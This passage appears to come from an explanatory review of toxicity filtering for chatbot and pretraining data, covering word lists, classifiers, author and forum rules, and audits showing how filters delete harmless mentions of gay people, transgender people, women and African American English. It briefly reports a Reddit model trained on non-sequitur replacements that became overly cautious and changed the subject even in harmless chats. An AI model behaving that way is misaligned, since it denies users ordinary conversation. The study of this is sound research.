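One of the two rules that Xu and colleagues tried was to drop a pair if the classifier flagged either the context or the response. This removed 30% of the pairs. A rough calculation suggests why the loss was so large. A classifier in the same study flagged 16.5% of human replies on Reddit. If a pair consisted of two comments and the flags fell on them independently, the share of pairs with at least one flag would be

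$$1 - (1 - 0.165)^2 \approx 0.30$$

The close match is partly luck, because hostile comments cluster together and a context can contain several turns. Still, it suggests that checking the context nearly doubled the amount of data deleted.

In one deleted pair that Xu and colleagues print, someone says "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and gets the answer "I accept that I hate you too." A chatbot doesn't need to learn that reply, but the rule would also have deleted a kind or funny answer to the same remark. Xu and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that people are often aggressive toward chatbots and that a model trained without hostile input won't have learned how to respond to it.

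Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *MDIA*, built a dataset of Reddit conversations in 46 languages. They collected 100 toxic phrases in English, translated them with Google's translator, and deleted every comment that contained a phrase from the resulting list. Each example is one comment and one reply, so deleting either one removed the pair. The filter removed 22.5% of the dialogues.

That is a lot for a list based on 100 phrases. Xu and colleagues' word list matched 8.8% of human replies on Reddit, which would come to about 17% of pairs by the calculation above. Machine translation may explain some of the difference, since a phrase translated without its context can become an ordinary expression. The dataset's makers report that the filter worked, based on human checks of the remaining text for toxicity, but they give no figures and don't say how much harmless conversation it removed.

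### Deleting authors and forums

Xu and colleagues' other rule removed everything by any author with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left only 30% of the corpus. If the average rate of flagged replies really was around 16.5%, a typical Reddit user could have been over the limit. The rule is also harsh on people who post rarely, because one flagged post removes everything by somebody with eight posts or fewer, while somebody with 1,000 posts can have 120 flagged and keep every post.

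The author rule deleted more than twice as much as the pair rule, but it still left many utterances that the classifier flagged as unsafe, and the resulting model was less safe. Xu and colleagues conclude that many otherwise civil people sometimes use toxic language. They suggest that developers could apply both rules, but they didn't try it.

Removing an author can also damage the conversations that remain. If the filter removes Ben's comment from the contexts as well, Chloe's "that's untrue" appears as a reply to Ana's question about a present.

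Forum rules go further and delete conversations without individual checks, as DialoGPT's developers did with many subreddits. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 26,123 subreddits that were excluded because Reddit had banned them or because more than 10% of their posts were tagged "not safe for work", a label for sexual and other explicit material. Almost nine in ten posts in a forum excluded under the 10% rule could have been untagged.

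The main advantage of these broad rules is that they can remove attacks the detector doesn't recognise. In a forum devoted to hating some group, much of the conversation is coded or consists of people agreeing with each other, and a text classifier will miss a good deal of it. A forum ban removes all of it, along with any rebuttals from visitors. An author rule also removes coded posts if the person who writes them posts enough recognisable attacks. Neither rule removes the occasional vile comment from a usually civil person in an ordinary forum.

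For *GODEL*, a later Microsoft dialogue model, Peng, Galley and colleagues (2022) combined several of these methods. They filtered Reddit by blocked words, removed "troll" responses, such as those with many downvotes, and excluded whole subreddits that were banned or not safe for work. This left 25% of the data. GODEL used the 147 million conversations collected for DialoGPT, so the figure may well describe DialoGPT's filtering too. It covers all the rules together, so it doesn't show which one deleted the most. Peng and colleagues say that social bias expressed without overtly offensive terms remained in the data.

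Downvotes come from people who have read the conversation, so they could distinguish Chloe from Ben, which a context check cannot do. However, they measure what a particular forum dislikes, and in a forum full of people like Ben, Chloe would get the downvotes.

### Deleting pages or sentences

Filters for general pretraining data usually delete whole web pages. C4, for example, excludes every page that contained any word on the Shutterstock list. This filter would delete an entire page on the history of racism if it quoted one listed slur, and it would keep a racist page that avoided the listed words.

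*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran a sentence classifier over C4 and counted a page as toxic if the classifier flagged at least one sentence. By this measure, 5.75% of the pages were still toxic. Some of them must contain attacks that the word list missed, but the measure is very sensitive to false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags just 0.2% of harmless sentences, it will flag about 6% of harmless 30-sentence pages. A filter that uses this measure will therefore delete long pages more often than short ones, whatever their topic.

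A developer can instead give the whole page a single score. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested page filters at five toxicity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on Perspective's scale, although it describes 0.7 to 0.9 as the advisable range for moderating comments. Scoring the whole page keeps a long article from being deleted because of one sentence, but it can also let a vicious sentence through when the rest of the article is mild.

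*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a less drastic word-list filter used for ELMOD, a small German-first language model. It deletes a page only if the proportion of profane words is high enough, so an isolated term doesn't remove it. This spares pages about the history of racism, but the filter also keeps attacks that contain no profanity.

Dolma's developers cleaned the corpus sentence by sentence, using small classifiers for hate and explicit content. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, which deletes anything with even a slight sign of toxicity, removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on benchmarks after the stricter filtering, but the developers chose the looser threshold because they needed more text. The benchmarks tested general language ability, such as choosing a sensible ending to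 a passage, so they are weak evidence of how well a model converses.

Deleting only the flagged sentences keeps most of the page, but the remaining text may refer to something that was deleted. Suppose an article quotes a politician's claim that some minority is dangerous and continues, "There is no evidence for this." If the filter removes the quotation, the model is trained on the denial without the claim.

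### What developers report about current models

Apertus, a Swiss family of open models from 2025, has one of the most fully documented toxicity filters among recent models. Its developers trained a classifier for each of nine languages, scored web pages, and deleted the highest-scoring 5% in each language.

Deleting the same share of pages in every language prevents any language from losing a much larger proportion of its text than another, but the share stays the same regardless of how much of the text is toxic. When the share is 5%, at least four in five of the deleted pages are harmless if 1% of a language's pages are toxic, and at least half of the toxic pages remain if 10% are.

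The classifiers learned mainly from labels in *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). The language model Llama 3.1 produced these labels by scoring old books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. Four dimensions cover prejudice (race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability), which is closer to identity-targeted toxicity than a general toxicity label. The fifth is violence, and Llama 3.1 tended to score any description of a violent event above 0. Apertus treated any text with a total score above 0 as toxic, so a report of a battle could count as toxic.

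Classifiers can also do badly on text from a different period than their training data. Arnett and colleagues found that a classifier trained on modern web text did badly on historical documents, partly because it reacted to capital letters and to words such as "army". A classifier trained on historical documents could have similar trouble with modern web text.

The Apertus filter also had large gaps. The developers didn't apply it to two collections of educational web pages, which they considered clean enough. These collections supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens. Most of the 1,811 languages in the training data had no toxicity filter.

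The Allen Institute's OLMo models show how much practice can change within one organisation. For Dolma, the developers collected 378 million Reddit posts and treated each comment as a separate document, because this gave better benchmark results than keeping threads together. Comments therefore had no context, so there were no context-response pairs to delete. Chloe's rebuttal would have been its own document, but the developers also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters. That rule would have removed every turn of the invented thread, and it removes nearly all short replies like "So true" from the Reddit data.

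Later versions have no separate Reddit portion. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources of OLMo 2 as web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopedic text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that web pages make up 76% of the pretraining mix for OLMo 2's successor. The pipeline for these pages blocks addresses of spam and adult sites, drops repetitive or garbled text, removes duplicates, and sorts pages by topic and quality. None of these steps uses a hate classifier. The quality classifier may still exclude some hateful pages, because its examples of good text were questions and answers and conversations with chatbots, but a well-written racist essay could score well.

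Arnett and colleagues report that Meta filtered Llama 3's pretraining data partly with a blacklist of web addresses. They point out that such lists may reduce pornography effectively but don't directly deal with other kinds of offensive text. An address list also has to keep or remove a whole site, so it can't remove one hostile thread from an otherwise ordinary forum.

Some developers set toxic text aside instead of deleting it. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus whose developers separated out 498,892 of 83.6 million documents (0.6%) for high toxicity and kept them for research. Keeping the text takes few resources and lets other people check what the filter removed, which they can't do when a developer publishes only the surviving text.

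Many developers disclose too little for outsiders to make such a check. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that many prominent models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, came with no account of how their pretraining data was built. For others, including GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, the developers described their methods but didn't explain their reasons or the effects. A company that says only that it "filters for safety" hasn't disclosed which text it flags, how much it deletes around each flag, or what share of the data it removes.

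### Why it is not enough to clean the fine-tuning data

Cleaning the fine-tuning data is cheap because there is so little of it. But a model that has already learned from hostile text in pretraining doesn't simply forget it. Xu and colleagues compared a model trained only on Reddit with the same model after fine-tuning on polite crowdsourced chats. They measured both in three settings:

| Conversations the model had to continue | Measure | Reddit only | After polite fine-tuning |
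|---|---|---|---|
| Polite crowdsourced chats | Replies flagged by a classifier | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Reddit threads | Replies flagged by a classifier | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Deliberate provocation | Replies that people judged safe | 57.2% | 55.0% |

Fine-tuning cut the rate of flagged replies by more than three quarters in polite chats and by about half on Reddit, but it did not help under provocation. In the provocation test, which used 180 conversations, the number of safe replies fell from about 103 to about 99, a decline that is probably noise.

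This pattern fits how fine-tuning works, which is by raising the probability of good replies to the contexts in the fine-tuning data. If nearly all of those contexts are friendly, the model sees very few examples of how to answer hostile ones, and its replies to them still depend largely on what it learned from Reddit. Developers who include hostile contexts with suitable replies in their fine-tuning data, as makers of current assistants commonly do, should get better results than these.

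Some evidence also favours late cleaning. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on non-toxic text was among the most promising ways to reduce toxicity. It nevertheless argues for testing filters at every stage of training, because 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data had a Perspective score of at least 0.5. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend filtering the pretraining data, but they did not run the provocation test on their own filtered models. Their results therefore show that polite fine-tuning failed that test, but not whether filtering the pretraining data would have worked better.

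## What the filters remove besides attacks

A filter for pretraining data has to classify a huge number of harmless sentences that mention an identity group, and detectors are unusually bad at this. For example, early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high score. A developer who filters by such scores removes some of what gay people write about themselves along with attacks on them.

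### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

The cause lay in the training data, as Dixon, Li and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Their classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the chance that a comment is toxic if it contains the word:

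$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{toxic})\;P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{word})}$$

In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The formula therefore gives 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, for "gay". The table repeats the calculation for other words. The published percentages are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
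|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier can reduce its errors on this data by raising the score of any comment that contains "gay". It could reduce them further by learning to tell insults from descriptions, and the type of network that Dixon and colleagues used can take context into account. But only about 640 of the 127,820 comments (0.5%) contained "gay", and perhaps 270 of those were harmless, so the classifier had few examples from which to learn the difference. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a harmless comment like "I am a gay man" can score higher for its length as well as for the word "gay".

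More careful labelling would not have prevented this. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports an audit which found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that the labels were correct. In the table above only "gay" exceeds half, but a word can be a useful signal without a majority. Raters' prejudices, the choice of which comments to label, and the mix of people who are online may also contribute to the skew, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019).

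Slides from Data Council give examples of toxicity scores. The announcement "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scores 0.82, a sentence explaining that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scores 0.52, and a definition of the word "Muslim" scores 0.46. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete the announcement and the explanation and barely keep the definition.

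Dixon and colleagues partly corrected the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that each overrepresented term appeared in toxic and harmless text in roughly normal proportions at every length. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences that combined identity terms with templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else". The gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate shrank by 29% in total. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help.

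On ordinary comments, the repaired classifier did almost as well as the original. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, was 0.959, compared with 0.960 before. A developer who tested only on ordinary comments would not have noticed the problem or the repair.

### What is left of one group's mentions

Suppose a corpus contains 50,000 utterances that mention a particular group, and 5,000 of them are attacks. The filter has 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate on harmless mentions of the group.

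| | Before filtering | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmless mentions | 45,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| All mentions | 50,000 | 13,500 | 36,500 |

The filter reduces attacks from 10% of mentions of the group to 1.4%, which is a success by the usual measure, but it deletes two harmless mentions for every attack it removes. If it also deletes 2% of harmless text on other subjects, harmless talk about this group shrinks by about 18% relative to that other text.

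With A attacks, H harmless mentions, recall r and false positive rate f, the share of attacks among the remaining mentions is

$$\frac{(1-r)\,A}{(1-r)\,A + (1-f)\,H}$$

The false positive rate f barely affects the share of attacks among the remaining mentions, which would be 1.1% instead of 1.4% if f were zero. A developer who tracks only the toxicity of the remaining text will therefore hardly notice the 9,000 deleted utterances.

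The 20% is invented, and real false-positive rates vary widely. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues measured a rate of about 10% for a strong classifier on harmless tweets that mention a minority. At that rate, the filter would delete one harmless mention per attack.

Those 9,000 would mostly be the harmless mentions that look most like attacks, such as someone's account of what classmates shouted at them, or an argument with a bigot. Removing them is a problem for a dialogue model, because these are the parts of the corpus where people talk to each other about belonging to the group.

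### African American English

A filter can also remove text by members of a group when the text mentions no group. African American English is a variety of English used by many African Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives Perspective's scores for two sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, scored 95%.

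Sap and colleagues looked for the cause in two sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets, using the writers' locations and US census data. In a set of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability of African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but −0.06 with the label "hate speech". In a set of about 100,000, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". The dialect was thus correlated much more strongly with labels for rude language than with labels for hate. A filter that merges the two kinds of label, as many do, will remove a lot of text in this dialect for little gain in removing attacks on groups.

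The way researchers collected the smaller set probably made matters worse. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, and 77% of the tweets were labeled "offensive". Such lists include reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility.

Classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on the two sets reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the smaller set labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (the researchers' term for the variety that the model associates with white users). It missed 7.9% of the toxic tweets in white-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English. The gap was smaller on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, where the classifier flagged about 20% of African American users' tweets as offensive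 and 13.5% of white users' tweets. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so treating the gap as bias requires assuming that the two groups are equally offensive on average, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labels change when annotators are prompted to consider dialect or race. Without any information about dialect, crowdworkers said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, a detector's training labels depend partly on the instructions annotators receive.

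Zhou and colleagues tested whether correcting the labels would help. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier found the rewritten version harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84%. A classifier trained on the corrected labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on African American English, down from 16.8%. The best of several methods that left the labels unchanged reduced the rate to 13.7%, and most of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

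The correction did not remove all of the bias, since the new classifier still flagged African American users' tweets about one and a half times as often as white users'. Zhou and colleagues also warn against using GPT-3's rewritings in a real system, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little text in the dialect and can add toxicity of its own. Their experiment is more useful as evidence of where the bias comes from than as a method for removing it.

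### What a word list took out of C4

Word lists can be just as lopsided as learned filters. The Shutterstock list, which C4's makers used to delete whole pages, has more than 400 entries. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the company's engineers wrote it to keep embarrassing words out of search suggestions. Banning "sex" makes sense for that purpose because a missing suggestion barely affects the user, but deleting a whole page about sex education is a larger loss.

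Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. Longer pages are more likely to be deleted because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

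Dodge and colleagues had an algorithm sort 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, which the list should catch, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and baby care.

For identity groups they calculated pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a mention and a deletion occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

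$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mention and deletion})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{deletion})}$$

A value of zero means no connection, and a positive value means that pages with the mention are removed more often than average. Sexual orientations had the highest values, well above races and ethnicities. That could be because the list catches pornography, which uses "lesbian" as a category, so Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted pages. They found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but a loss of this size is hard to justify when the list didn't need to be this crude.

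The gap between dialects was larger. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These rates rely on the dialect model that Sap and colleagues used, which was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough. African American English made up only about 0.1% of the pages even before filtering, which suggests that a developer who wants the dialect in the corpus would have to collect more of it as well as stop deleting it.

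### Seven filters on the same web pages

C4 is one corpus filtered with one list, whereas *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared several filters on the same text. It first reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, the newest from about the end of 2024, to see which filters developers use. Reports on ten model families, including Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any filter for harmful pretraining text. Hardly any developers had measured how filtering affects particular groups, though Dolma's developers had tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

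Stranisci and Hardmeier then took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages, and searched them for the names of people with an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of these people. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

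| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
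| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Filters other than the quality filters generally removed more mentions of women than of men, by a factor of two to four with profanity-check and Dolma's classifier. With Perspective, the difference was a handful of mentions per sample. The filters did not consistently remove more mentions of people of post-colonial origin than of Westerners, and the Shutterstock list removed more mentions of Westerners.

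Pornography explains some of the gender gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't among the top five before filtering. For men, the list of occupations hardly changed. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, though it changes which women appear in a model's training data.

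Some of the words that triggered the lists also appear in harmless sentences. The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a first name, so the list presumably deleted some sentences about Dick Cheney from a collection about famous people. The most frequent Hatebase matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", and deleting every sentence that contains "married to" will remove a lot of harmless biography.

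The classifiers also differed in which sentences they flagged for removal. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, but profanity-check caught only 35.8% of those, so both classifiers flagged only about a quarter of the sentences that either one did. Perspective flagged only 459, and profanity-check flagged 90% of those too.

The quality filters compare each page with examples of good writing and delete it if the resemblance is too weak. They are not meant to find toxicity, and they mostly leave hateful pages in place, although developers sometimes hope they will remove them. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful (the published table gives 90.5% and the text 93.5%). The filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.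 Both filters therefore left the corpus with a slightly higher concentration of flagged sentences than before.

These results cover only mentions of named individuals. A sentence about Angela Merkel counts as a mention of a Western woman, but a sentence about women in general isn't counted. The study therefore doesn't show how often filters delete mentions of a group itself.

### Mentions of transgender people and women

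A follow-up fills part of that gap. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, searched Common Crawl sentences for words that refer to genders and nationalities, as well as for named people. They ran four pretraining filters on them, and also three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output while people use it. These are the percentages that each system flagged:

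| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase list (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
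| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the guardrails but for only one of the four filters, the Shutterstock list, which flags transgender people and women clearly more often. Hatebase flags transgender people less often because its vocabulary contains hardly any words for them. The other two filters show little difference.

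A developer could use one of the guardrails as a filter instead of a word list. The guardrails' classifications are closer to the Shutterstock list's than to any other filter's, and they show the same disparities. Switching from a list of sexual words to a modern safety model would therefore not necessarily protect mentions of transgender people from removal.

The rates in the table are far too high to apply to the web as a whole. Stranisci and colleagues say that at least one filter had flagged each of these sentences, but then the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. Comparisons between groups are safer but can also mislead. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, while Hatebase flagged 0.2%. Rates that extreme probably come from a batch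 of near-identical sexual advertisements rather than from filters reacting to the names of countries.

### Whether people would have deleted the same text

Stranisci and colleagues also had two people read 500 of the sentences. These annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier describes how doctors scrape a wart to expose the blood clots inside it. In another that the annotators also wanted to keep, a reviewer compares a drag queen in a film to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

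The 88.5% figure is striking but uncertain. Both annotators were linguistics students on an internship, and their agreement was moderate (0.46 out of 1). The researchers also chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed, and such doubtful cases are likely to produce the most false alarms. Still, the figure is close to that of Ngo and colleagues, who used a different method and found that about nine in ten of the documents proposed for removal were not harmful. Low precision is also mathematically expected when attacks are rare.

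The annotators' reasons show that "keep" did not always mean "harmless". The researchers sorted them into categories:

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Represents a political view | 54 |
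| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

In the sex work category, the annotators marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal but kept one for call girls in Hyderabad, because without it "some sex worker could feel unrepresented". Deleting both would not clearly be a mistake. In the politics category, the annotators kept a sentence claiming that the Democrats let in masses of foreigners under the guise of asylum to win votes. They valued it as a political opinion, but many readers would call it an attack on immigrants.

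Each of the 500 is also a single sentence from a web page, without the surrounding text. In a conversation, the turns before and after would settle some of the doubtful cases, but none of these studies includes a comparable audit of filtered dialogue. The error is probably in the same direction for dialogue, because the filters are the same, but its size may well differ.

### The attacks that stay in

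The deleted mentions are harder to accept because the filters also miss attacks. In the 2026 audit, the immigration sentence got past all four filters. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Many of those are presumably false alarms too. If people would remove only 8.7% of them, as the annotators did with guardrail flags in general, the filters missed about 260 real cases. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) also found, in *What's in the Box?*, that hate speech remained in Common Crawl after filtering.

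Classifiers miss attacks and delete harmless mentions, both largely because they rely too heavily on individual words. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifier on messages that crowdworkers for Dinan and colleagues had written to evade detection, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". The classifier did badly on these messages, and it also flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words.

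A version of the classifier trained to give less weight to swear words found more of the disguised attacks and wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless swearing, down from 65%. However, its accuracy on ordinary tweets fell from 94% to 90%, and its false positive rate on harmless mentions of minorities rose from 10% to 14%, apparently because it relied more on the names of groups.

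## Filtered and unfiltered dialogue models compared

Filters delete harmless text and miss attacks, but they could still produce a better chatbot. Xu and colleagues tested this for pretraining, using models they trained from scratch on Reddit. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it for fine-tuning in *Optimus*, using three existing models and a mixture of polite and toxic conversations.

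### Four versions of a Reddit model

Xu and colleagues trained four models with 400 million parameters each, because so many experiments with their main model of 2.7 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. They trained one on the whole Reddit corpus, one on the 30% of the data that the author rule kept, and one on the 70% that the pair rule kept.

For the fourth model, the researchers deleted half of the examples in which the classifier flagged the reply or the turn just before it. In the other half, they replaced the reply with a non-sequitur, a stock reply that changes the subject. It begins "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposes one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as paddleboarding. They replaced only half so that non-sequiturs wouldn't make up too much of the training data. If the classifier flagged 30% of the data, as it did under the pair rule, about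 one in six of the remaining examples had a non-sequitur as the reply.

Each model then replied to contexts from Reddit, and the replies were checked with a classifier and a word list. Perplexity and word-overlap F1 were measured on ConvAI2, a dataset of polite chats between strangers.

| Training data | Reddit replies flagged by the classifier | Reddit replies with a listed word | ConvAI2 perplexity | ConvAI2 F1 |
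|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 15.9% | 4.3% | 17.3 | 0.153 |
| Author rule | 11.1% | 1.8% | 17.2 | 0.157 |
| Pair rule | 5.8% | 1.1% | 17.2 | 0.154 |
| Non-sequitur replacement | 0.05% | 0.1% | 18.2 | 0.072 |

On the 2,000 Reddit contexts in the test, the pair rule reduced the number of flagged replies from about 318 to about 116, and the author rule reduced it to about 222. Neither rule measurably reduced response quality. A fall in perplexity from 17.3 to 17.2 means the model gave each token of the human reply about 0.6% more probability on average, and the differences in F1 are just as negligible.

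Replacement cut flagged replies to about one in 2,000, but it halved F1. Xu and colleagues explain that the model had become overly cautious and changed the subject too often, even in harmless chats.

### What fine-tuning does to the difference

A developer would normally fine-tune a Reddit model before releasing it, so the results after fine-tuning matter more. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the usual polite crowdsourced datasets. For the replacement model, they also tried mixing a smaller and a larger amount of non-sequiturs into the fine-tuning data.

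| Pretraining data, followed by polite fine-tuning | Reddit replies flagged | ConvAI2 perplexity | ConvAI2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author rule | 6.4% | 12.8 | 0.184 |
| Pair rule | 6.8% | 13.1 | 0.185 |
| Replacement | 13.2% | 13.4 | 0.187 |
| Replacement, with some non-sequiturs in fine-tuning | 6.1% | 13.7 | 0.187 |
| Replacement, with three times as many | 0.2% | 13.4 | 0.186 |

After fine-tuning, the pair rule has no clear advantage over the author rule. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is about eight replies in 2,000, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues' claim that the pair rule is significantly safer holds only for the models before fine-tuning.

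The table has no row for an unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning, which is the comparison a developer would most want. The larger models provide a basis for a rough guess. Polite fine-tuning roughly halved the large Reddit model's flag rate, and a proportional reduction would lower the small unfiltered model's rate from 15.9% to about 8%. Filtering would then reduce the flag rate by one or two percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with ten before it. This guess could be well off, but the ten-point difference is clearly not a safe estimate of what users would notice.

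The replacement model's flag rate rose from 0.05% to 13.2% after fine-tuning, presumably because the polite chats contained no non-sequiturs and the model stopped using them. The final rate is harder to explain. The model's pretraining data, like the pair-rule model's, contained no flagged replies, so one would expect it to end up near that model's 6.8%. Yet fewer of its replies contained words from the word list, 0.5% compared with 0.9% for the pair-rule model. Xu and colleagues offer no explanation, and because each model was trained only once, it may not be worth looking for one.

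### Whether fewer flags mean fewer attacks

The classifier that scored the replies is likely to miss the same toxic language as the one that filtered the training data. Xu and colleagues don't name the filtering classifier, but every candidate was trained on the same Wikipedia comments and crowdworkers' messages as the scoring classifier. If neither flags "Women exaggerate problems they have at work" as an attack, the sentence stays in the training data, and similar replies from the model aren't counted as toxic.

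Xu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. They don't use a classifier to score chatbots that have one built in, because a chatbot would look perfect if the same classifier screened and scored it. A filtered model is less closely tied to the scoring classifier, but its score is biased in the same direction. The word list is a partial check, at least for explicit language, because it wasn't learned from those labels. It also showed a large drop, from 4.3% to 1.1%.

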